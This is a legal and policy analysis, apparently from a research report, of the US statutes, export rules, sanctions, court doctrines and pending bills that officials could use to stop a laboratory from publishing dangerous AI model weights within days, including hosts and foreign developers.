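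Officials could follow Vagle's advice in Lawfare and build some of these safeguards into their letter on Monday evening, without changing the regulations. In the letter, they could name the ability that concerns them, say what evidence would satisfy them, and promise a decision within days. The Justice Department could then file its own lawsuit on Tuesday, so the laboratory would not have to sue. If the judge granted a restraining order, the laboratory could no longer ignore the letter, publish on Thursday and defend itself later.

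## How fast an emergency rule can lawfully take effect

A BIS letter can bind one laboratory on Monday evening, but BIS can change the published exclusion only by amending the Export Administration Regulations. Most agencies need months to make a rule. BIS can do it in days because Congress has exempted it from nearly all the usual procedure, and the same exemption makes its rules unusually hard to challenge in court.

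### The ordinary procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how most federal agencies make rules. Under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, an agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and considers public comments. It then publishes a final rule with an explanation and waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

The President's budget office also reviews important rules, once before the proposal and again before the final version. Mark and Scher say each review can take up to 90 days and the comment period 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for a complex rule. If each review took the full 90 days, a rule that officials began on December 7 would take effect in August at the earliest, not counting the time to draft it. An agency that wanted to send the same questions to ten or more developers would need separate approval, which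 can take up to 208 days.

### Good cause

Section 553(b)(B) lets an agency skip the proposal and comments if it finds "good cause" to think them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Section 553(d)(3) also lets it waive the 30-day wait for good cause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) cites an audit which found that agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules without a proposal from 2003 to 2010, and usually gave good cause as a reason. But judges read the exception narrowly. They want evidence that waiting would cause a specific harm, and they are suspicious of an agency that claims an emergency after months of doing nothing.

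In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, accepted the government's claim that it had good cause to issue a rule without first asking for comments. The 2003 rule, made after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let the government suspend or revoke the certificates of pilots it considered security risks. The court agreed that waiting for comments could have left dangerous people with licences to fly.

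In *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Co. v. FERC* (1992), the same court rejected energy regulators' justification for tightening pipeline construction requirements without notice. The regulators feared that companies would rush to build before the new rule began. The court saw no evidence that they would, since companies plan such projects long in advance. It distinguished cases from the 1970s in which officials had changed oil price controls without warning, because sellers who knew that a price freeze was coming could have raised their prices overnight.

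Weights can be published quickly, much as a price can be changed, whereas a pipeline takes a long time to build. If an agency proposed a ban on Monday and asked for comments, the laboratory in the 72-hour example could upload its file that afternoon. ACUS, a federal agency that recommends procedural improvements, lists rules that advance notice would defeat among its standard examples of good cause. The agency issuing the ban would still need evidence, which could include the laboratory's announced release date and published test results.

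Agencies that skip the proposal often issue an "interim final rule", which binds people at once while the agency takes comments. If the agency later replaces it with a final rule, challengers can do little about the missing proposal, because the Supreme Court accepted comments on an interim rule as sufficient in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). Many interim rules last a long time. By one count that the Congressional Research Service cites, agencies in the first Trump administration never replaced 82 per cent of their interim rules with final ones.

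### The foreign affairs exception

Section 553(a)(1) exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function", so an agency that can use this exception can skip public comment and the 30-day wait. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) tried to widen the exception by declaring that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function.

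The declaration would cover a rule against putting weights where foreigners can download them. But in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, Claussen and Meyer (2025) expect courts to reject it, because nearly every agency now regulates something with an international element. Judges decide for themselves what the foreign affairs exception means, and they often ask whether public comment would clearly harm foreign relations. An agency would struggle to show that for a rule whose immediate effect is to stop an American company from uploading a file in the United States.

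### The export agency's exemption

BIS does not need either exception. Section 4821 of title 50 (the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, 2024) exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, which cover the rulemaking procedure and most of the provisions on judicial review. An older export statute had a similar exemption, but in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* Congress added that it wanted export controls to be opened for public comment first where practicable. Section 4821 has no similar statement. It requires the President to notify two congressional committees in advance of any amendment to the EAR and explain the reasons, but it sets no minimum notice period.

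BIS used this freedom in November 2026 for a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. It announced the rule on Sunday, November 15, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It filed the text for public inspection on Monday, and the rule took effect on Thursday, November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027. An earlier export rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), took effect on September 29, 2025, a day before the Federal Register published it.

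BIS can withdraw rules just as quickly. It suspended the September 2025 rule after six weeks and extended the suspension this November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) cites section 4821 as the reason for not seeking comments. The remote-access rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed classification 4E091 for model weights. BIS therefore cannot revive that control and would have to write a new one.

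These dates show only how fast a finished rule can take effect, not how long it takes to write. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the remote-access rule as long-awaited just before BIS released it. A rule on weights could be much shorter, perhaps one new paragraph in section 734.7 and a licence requirement, but officials would have only a day or two to define which models it covers.

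### What a developer can still challenge

Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour. The company denied the charge and argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human-rights abuses. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas held for the appeals court in Washington that section 4821 ruled out an ordinary challenge. The company could argue only that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, which requires a plain violation of a clear and mandatory statutory limit. The court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning that it was unlikely to succeed. It would not examine whether BIS had enough evidence or had properly explained its decision.

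This is a serious problem for the American laboratory because its best argument about the export rules, the published exclusion, rests on a regulation. Katsas doubted that courts can hear an *ultra vires* claim that an agency broke its own regulations, so a judge in Washington might refuse to decide whether the exclusion protects the upload. The laboratory could sue in California, where the ruling does not bind courts, or publish at its own risk and raise the exclusion as a defence if the government tried to punish it.

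Section 4821 does not bar constitutional claims, so the laboratory could still argue that the order violates the First Amendment or denies it due process. To get an emergency injunction, the laboratory must show irreparable harm. Even a short restraint would count as irreparable harm if the laboratory persuaded a judge that weights are speech.

Agencies without such an exemption also have to defend their reasoning. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its evidence. When the Pentagon listed the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company under a different statute, DJI was able to argue that the listing lacked evidence and an adequate explanation. On August 14, 2026, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v.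 United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) reversed part of the ruling against the company. If BIS faced the same review, the laboratory would quote the agency's January 2025 statement that the benefits of published weights outweighed their risks, and ask what had changed. BIS could point to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the laboratory's own tests.

### A new power under an old statute

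*Loper Bright* would usually help a developer when an agency first claims power over open models, because judges now give an agency's reading of a statute only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. As Mark and Scher explain, judges also consider whether the agency has been consistent, and BIS would be inconsistent if it now controlled what it deliberately exempted in 2025. But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply to actions under ECRA. Katsas wrote before *Loper Bright*, and the developer could argue that the decision changed how judges should read every statute. But the Court did not relax the *ultra vires* test afterwards, and in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) it repeated the comparison of such claims to a Hail Mary pass.

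The major questions doctrine can matter more than procedure, as two emergency rules on COVID-19 vaccination show. Both agencies had skipped the usual public comment period, and the Supreme Court decided both cases on January 13, 2022. It blocked a rule requiring about 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests, because the workplace-safety agency had no clear authority over a danger that people face everywhere. In *Biden v. Missouri*, it allowed a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that receive federal money, because the health department's statute let it set conditions to protect patients. The Court also accepted the expected winter surge as good cause for skipping public comment, even though the department had taken two months to write the rule.

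A BIS rule on weights has features of both. ECRA expressly covers software and technology, and one of its purposes is to prevent disruption of critical infrastructure. It also lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute if no law prohibits it, and Katsas read that clause broadly. But the laboratory would argue that deciding which AI models the public may have is a different power from controlling exports, and that BIS had never claimed that power before.

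Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign policy. Chief Justice Roberts applied it to emergency tariffs the next year, but a majority did not join him on that point. It is also unclear whether a developer can use the doctrine against BIS, because an *ultra vires* claim requires a clear prohibition, and the lack of a clear authorisation does not amount to one.

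### The Congressional Review Act

ECRA does not exempt BIS from the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires an agency to send a rule to both houses of Congress and GAO before the rule takes effect. A major rule, such as one that costs the economy $100 million a year, must normally wait 60 days. An agency can avoid the wait by finding good cause, and the President can waive it by an executive order that cites national security or an emergency.

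Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can overturn a rule by a simple majority in each house, but the President can veto the resolution. Most courts will not hear a complaint that an agency failed to submit its rule to Congress. The Act excludes rules that apply only to a particular party, so a letter to one laboratory would probably not be covered.

### Whom a court order would protect

Until 2025, a single judge could often block a federal policy for the whole country. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The Court left open whether judges can still "set aside" an unlawful rule for everyone under section 706 of the APA, as they often do when an agency has wrongly skipped public comment.

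ECRA makes section 706 unavailable against BIS, so if the laboratory won an injunction against an interim rule on weights, the rule would still bind other developers. They would have to bring their own cases or join a class action, which *CASA* still allows. Limiting the injunction to the laboratory would do little to contain this particular model, though, because the laboratory could publish it worldwide. A judge would probably have to protect the model's host as well, since the laboratory would not get complete relief if no host dared accept the upload.

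### A timetable for the 72 hours

Well-prepared officials could use a letter to stop the laboratory from publishing the weights while BIS amended the published exclusion. The schedule below is an optimistic estimate that assumes BIS could write its rule in about a day. It bases the letter's timing on Anthropic's letter and the rule's timing on the September 2025 rule, which took effect a day before the Federal Register printed it.

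| Time | Letter to the laboratory | Interim rule for all developers | The laboratory in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | Officials read the announcement and ask for the test results | BIS begins a draft | No order to challenge yet |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | BIS sends the letter, which binds at once | The White House alerts its reviewers and the two committees | Lawyers prepare a challenge |
| Tuesday | BIS tests rival models to support its case | Departments agree on the text, and the Commerce Department signs it | The laboratory sues in the morning and asks for a temporary restraining order against the letter |
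| Wednesday, 8:45 a.m. | The letter remains in force | The Federal Register office releases the rule for inspection, and it takes effect | The laboratory adds the rule to its lawsuit |
| Wednesday afternoon | Government lawyers defend the letter | They defend the rule at the same hearing | The judge hears both sides and may rule that evening |
| Thursday, before noon | The letter binds unless a judge has suspended it | The Federal Register prints the rule | The losing side asks an appeals court for help |

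The government's position is weakest before the rule takes effect on Wednesday morning, because the laboratory can still argue that the exclusion protects its upload. If the laboratory moved the release forward to Tuesday, only the letter or a restraining order could stop it. BIS could shorten this period by sending the laboratory the signed rule on Tuesday night, since an unpublished rule can bind someone who has actual notice of its terms. Once the rule is in force, the laboratory can no longer rely on the exclusion and has to rely mainly on the First Amendment.

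If the judge suspended both measures on Wednesday evening, the government would ask the appeals court for an administrative stay, which briefly puts a ruling on hold while the judges read the papers. Appeals courts can grant one within hours, and they would have a strong reason to, because nobody could recall published weights if the government later won. The laboratory could therefore still be unable to publish at noon on Thursday.

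## Foreign developers and the American sites that host their models

An appeals court could keep the American laboratory's weights offline past Thursday noon, but that would not stop the foreign laboratory from publishing its own. US officials faced a similar release in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 eleven days ahead and published the weights as planned on July 27.

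### The Kimi K3 dispute

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MacCarthy, and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its rivals.

On July 22, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable but did not condemn open models. He wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

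China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said companies in both countries practise distillation. Some Americans also doubted it. According to Uren, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance.

Officials had a weaker case for an emergency stop with K3 than they would in the 72-hour example. Kratsios's accusations did not concern what the model can do, and on July 23 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that it was significantly worse at hacking than other leading models.

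The administration already had plans to draw on. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025 and had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Security agencies had considered a public warning, and the White House had considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared.

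In 2025, a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off for fear of a quarrel with Beijing, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. BIS can put such a rule into effect within days, so the delay was diplomatic rather than procedural.

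### What the government had done by December 2026

The Information reported in July that BIS was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced American chips, and that talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary. In mid-October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the government had still not listed any open-weight developer over distillation. It had adopted, or soon would adopt, narrower measures:

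| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it restricts | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Homeland Security procurement order | Purchase and use by civilian agencies | DeepSeek, and products built on its models |
| October 19 | Trade-secret sanctions | American investment | Five Chinese firms tied to a former Google engineer |
| November 19 | BIS rule on remote access | Advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Companies based in China, including Moonshot |
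| Late November | Entity List additions | Exports to the listed firms | Megaspeed of Singapore and six other firms, one of them owned by Alibaba |

None of these measures bars Americans from downloading Kimi K3 or hosts from offering it. The November listings concern chips. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) names all seven listed firms, which do not include Moonshot or DeepSeek. BIS cited a risk that the firms would divert chips but did not claim that they had. Alibaba calls the listing of its subsidiary "erroneous" (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

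In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's commerce ministry was objecting to the ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies and to the trade-secret sanctions, although the headline could give the impression that Washington had sanctioned Moonshot in October.

### The Entity List

An exporter needs a licence to send a company on the Entity List anything that is subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse licences for the seven firms added in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The requirement applies to what the company receives, so Americans may still buy from it and download what it gives away. Axios therefore overstated the effect of a listing when it reported that one would effectively cut off American access to a laboratory's models unless the user had a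 licence.

BIS added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025. The company kept publishing weights, including those of GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July 2026 break-in. Accepting a file from a listed company is an import, which the list does not forbid. A cautious host might still close the company's account, since the host could break the rules by sending it controlled software or technical help.

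A listing is more likely to hurt a developer's next model, by making chips and equipment harder to get. The November rule on remote access works the same way. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for most shipments of such chips to five countries, including Indonesia and Thailand. That week Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This may slow Moonshot's future training, but K3's weights had already been public for almost four months.

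### The foreign direct product rule

Some goods made entirely abroad are subject to the EAR because their makers used American technology or equipment. BIS calls this the foreign direct product rule, and in 2020 it used a version of the rule to stop foreign factories from making chips with American tools for the Chinese company Huawei.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the idea to weights. If a developer abroad trained a sufficiently large closed model on advanced chips under US export controls, BIS treated the weights as subject to the EAR too. BIS exempted published weights, and in November 2026 it removed the classification the extension depended on.

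BIS could write a new version without the exemption. Moonshot would probably ignore a demand to apply for a licence, but American companies could not, because of a separate provision called General Prohibition Ten. It forbids people to store, use or forward an item subject to the EAR if they know its export broke the rules. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate the provision, since Huawei had probably obtained them illegally. By the same reasoning, a host that kept an unlicensed foreign model online might be breaking the law, and so might the model's users.

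Of the export theories, this one comes closest to a ban on a foreign model, but BIS has never applied it to weights. The agency would first have to narrow the published exclusion. It would also have to prove which chips the developer had used. In a post that Stan quotes, Kratsios claimed only that Moonshot had accessed Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand "likely to train its AI models". In the 72-hour example, officials know nothing about the foreign laboratory's chips and would have until Thursday to find out which ones it used.

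### Sanctions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions as well as listings. The harshest sanctions freeze a company's American property and forbid Americans to do business with the company. These would stop American customers from paying Moonshot for its online service and American cloud companies from renting it computers. Whether they would also stop people from downloading its weights depends on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

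A host might remove a model before finding out whether the law requires it. When OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, the code-sharing site GitHub took down the project's source code and suspended its developers' accounts the same day, though nobody had ordered it to remove anything. GitHub restored the code in read-only form the following month, after OFAC confirmed that the code itself was not off limits. A designation on Wednesday could have the same effect on Hugging Face, keeping the model offline for about the three weeks officials want. But OFAC would need grounds for the designation. President Obama's 2015 order on cyberattacks covers people who steal trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage, but not someone who merely intends to publish a dangerous program.

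A separate law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, took effect in January 2023 and requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The State Department used it in October 2026 against a startup founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, and four entities connected with an incubator that had invested in the startup. A jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing AI secrets, though a judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

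The department chose a mild sanction under the Act. The sanction bars Americans from investing in the firms or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Act also allows the government to freeze property, which would do more harm to a company like Moonshot.

Officials would first have to treat distillation as theft of a trade secret. A model's answers are not secret from the customer who receives them, and American law lets people study a product to work out how it was made. The government would reply that lying to get access is an improper way to obtain a secret, and could cite the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported. The argument is plausible, but officials would need time to collect the evidence. They sanctioned Ding's company two and a half years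 after police arrested him.

### Supply-chain orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". The short list of adversary governments includes China and Russia. To prohibit a transaction, Commerce must find that it poses an undue or unacceptable risk to the United States or its people. Its regulations define a transaction to include hosting applications "for consumer download", which is close to what Hugging Face does with models.

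Commerce first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The software had deep access to users' computers, and Commerce feared that the Russian government could make the company steal data or install malicious code. The ban stopped new sales after a month and updates after about three months. People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty.

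Commerce used this power slowly against Kaspersky. It notified the company of its initial finding in October 2023 and issued the final one eight months later, after considering the company's response. Its usual procedure gives a company 30 days to reply, which is too long to stop a release due within days. Commerce could write a rule in advance covering a whole class of models, as it did for Chinese software in connected cars, and the 2025 drafts may have been an attempt at this.

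The reasoning behind the Kaspersky ban fits open weights as badly as the reasoning behind Anthropic's supply-chain designation. Kaspersky could change its program on a customer's machine at any time, but Moonshot cannot access a copy of K3 that someone runs offline. The power would not apply to a laboratory in France, for instance.

The order is based on IEEPA, so the exemption for informational materials limits it too. Commerce seems to have considered this in the Kaspersky case, since it did not restrict the company's purely informational and educational services.

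### Procurement bans

Homeland Security had already told federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software in 2017. That directive led to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act the next year, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Under the act, a council drawn from several agencies investigates suppliers and makes recommendations. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

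Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin used the Act against DeepSeek. *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) dates the order printed in the Federal Register to July 24, although *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to June 26. The order became public only in October. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products that use its models, unless they obtain an exception. Mullin's main concern was that DeepSeek stores users' data in China. That concern does not apply when an agency runs the weights on its own computers.

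Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But the order puts pressure on American software companies, because they cannot sell products built on DeepSeek to civilian agencies. Congress could add to this pressure with a Senate defence bill, described by Zhou, that would bar the Pentagon from using models by Moonshot, Alibaba and eight other Chinese companies, as well as models derived from them. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that this approach was "slower and more durable" than a ban. It may well reduce the use of Chinese models in the long run, but it cannot stop the publication of model weights at short notice.

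### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress acted more directly against TikTok by passing a law that forbade American app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The ban applied to those companies rather than to ByteDance, and the penalty was $5,000 for each American user who got the app through them.

The President can apply the same law to other apps, but not to downloadable model weights, because it covers only websites and applications through which at least a million people a month can share content from their own accounts. The President must also publish a notice and report to Congress at least 30 days before naming another app, and the company then has 270 days to sell it.

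TikTok and some of its users challenged the law, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). The Court assumed that the law burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress had targeted a foreign adversary's control of the app rather than any message. It accepted that China might use the app to collect sensitive data on 170 million Americans. It also stressed "the inherent narrowness" of its decision.

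The government would cite the case to show that it may restrict American distributors to limit a foreign adversary's influence, even when many Americans want the product. But published weights send nothing back to their developer, so they don't pose the danger that persuaded the Court. Officials in the 72-hour example would also struggle to convince a judge that they were concerned with foreign control, because they want to stop an American model for the same reason as the foreign one.

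The decision does help the government in one way. The 2020 rulings in TikTok's favor depended on IEEPA's exemption, and Congress avoided that exemption by passing a new statute.

### Whose speech rights count

The foreign laboratory could not raise a First Amendment defence of its own. In 2020 the dispute over AIDS funding returned to the Supreme Court in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. The American groups that had won in 2013 wanted their foreign affiliates to be exempt too from the requirement to adopt a policy against prostitution. The Court refused by five votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

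Americans have a First Amendment right to receive foreign publications, even if the author has no First Amendment rights. From 1962, a federal statute required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad and deliver it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. When the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, he sued instead of returning the card. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the statute without dissent, reasoning that many people would be afraid to ask the government for such material.

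If weights are speech, *Lamont* would protect Americans' right to download a foreign model, and might even bar a milder rule that made them register first. But the statute in *Lamont* singled out a political viewpoint, which an order against a hacking tool would not do. The government could also cite *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Attorney General had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The Court agreed that the professors had a right to hear him but would not weigh that right against the Attorney General's reason, which it found legitimate on its face. A judge might defer in the same way on a foreign file, though *Mandel* concerned immigration, where courts give the government unusual freedom.

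### Ordering a host to remove a file

US courts can easily reach an American host, but officials would still need a law behind any order to it.

A foreign laboratory's unpublished file comes under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) when it arrives on an American server. BIS could then send the host a letter requiring a licence before it let anyone abroad download the file. The laboratory could avoid this by publishing first on a site in its own country, because the EAR's exclusion for published material would then cover the file. Chinese developers can use ModelScope, a host run by Alibaba, for this.

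A presidential order under IEEPA would avoid that problem but would still be subject to the exemption for informational materials. The executive order that the White House considered in 2025 would have faced another objection. Nobody can guarantee that weights contain no hidden flaw, so a host required to do so would have to remove every Chinese model. In *Smith v. California*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar burden on a bookseller. The President would also have needed a statute authorizing him to impose liability on hosts.

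The government could instead ask a judge for an injunction. If the court had no power over the laboratory, the government would have to sue the host and show that hosting the file was unlawful. The host might invoke section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court relied on it to overturn an order requiring the review site Yelp to remove a user's comments. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so it would help the host less if hosting the file were a crime.

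Judges have also considered how much lawful material an order removes. Pennsylvania once let its attorney general order internet providers to block sites carrying child sexual abuse images. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal judge struck the law down, partly because providers had blocked more than a million innocent sites to block fewer than 400 targeted ones. An order to delete one model from Hugging Face would be far more precise. The judge also objected that nobody had to hear the other side before a site was blocked, and officials could meet that objection by going to court first.

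A host may remove a file under its own terms of use, without a government order. Officials may ask it to do so, as long as they do not make the kind of threats the Supreme Court barred in *Bantam Books*. In the 72-hour example, a request supported by good test results might be the quickest way to keep both models off Hugging Face on Thursday. Hugging Face might hesitate because it relied on an open Chinese model itself in July.

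### Beyond the reach of US courts

None of this affects a laboratory that uploads its file to a server in its own country.

Courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly said otherwise, as the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Congress did so for export controls, which apply to American goods anywhere in the world. But many of the laws that might apply to publication, including the ban on distributing weapons instructions, don't clearly say that they apply abroad. If a Chinese laboratory uploaded its model weights to an American server, the presumption might not protect it, because it would have acted in the United States. If it used a Chinese server instead, all its conduct would be in China.

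A court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant. Uploading files under a contract with an American host might create enough of a connection to the United States, but running a website that Americans can visit usually does not. Even if a judge issued an order, a foreign court would probably not enforce it. American courts have treated foreign orders similarly. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep Nazi memorabilia away from French users. The next year a federal judge in California ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with the First Amendment, though an appeals court later dismissed the case without deciding that question.

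The laboratory's executives would have more to fear when they travelled. Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in Vancouver in 2018 at the request of the United States, and she could not go home for almost three years. Prosecutors can make such a request only for a crime that both countries recognise, and publishing a model may not be a crime in either.

The government has no general power to make American internet providers block a foreign website. Congress considered a bill to allow this for sites that infringe copyright, but dropped it in January 2012 after large online protests. Americans could therefore download a foreign laboratory's weights from ModelScope even if every American host refused them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls a ban on such models nearly impossible to enforce for this reason.

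The laboratory's own government has the clearest power to stop the foreign release. Uren cites reports in July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese open-weight models, and thinks it will not tolerate the publication of dangerous ones for long. The Chinese commerce ministry mentioned an existing US–China dialogue on AI in its October protest. On Monday evening, American officials could use that dialogue to send Beijing their evidence about a Chinese laboratory's model and ask for a three-week delay. But Beijing has just accused them of abusing national security to suppress Chinese companies, and it might want the American laboratory's release stopped as well.

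## What new legislation would have to contain

Congress could give American officials clear power over an American laboratory and any American host of the weights, although they still could not compel Beijing to act. If the statute explicitly covered publishing weights, the laboratory could no longer argue that Congress had never authorised officials to control publication. It could still challenge the statute under the First Amendment, so the details of the power would also matter.

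### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the bill, three from each party. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. On December 2, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

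Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in what a developer must do before a release:

| Bill | Condition for release | Who tests the model | Who can block a release |
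|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | No approval and no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | In the July text, the Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR | Government approval | Independent organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if the release seems unacceptably dangerous |

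MONITOR would work best in the 72-hour example. The laboratory would need approval before it could lawfully upload its weights on Thursday, so officials would not have to act on Monday. Under the other two bills, they would need an emergency order. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes SAFE's emergency power as one to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary would get this power almost as soon as the bill became law, whereas most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later.

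The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would not help in the example because it covers remote use, not publication, and would leave the exclusion for published material unchanged.

The sponsors of FRONTIER turned part of a longer discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress. But this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

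### Whether the bills cover published weights

A law about "releasing" or "deploying" a model covers uploading its weights only if the law's definitions of those terms include it. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", all of which people can do with downloaded weights. The bill also gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a significant change in how a developer deploys it.

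However, the definition excludes giving a third party a model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. An open-weight developer could say that it publishes for this purpose. The government would answer that most people who download a model want to use it, but Congress could avoid this dispute by limiting the exclusion to named recipients who agree not to pass on the file.

A more explicit 2025 Senate bill would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and it defines "deploy" to include an open-source release, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. MONITOR and SAFE would need similar wording to avoid a dispute like the one over what counts as an export.

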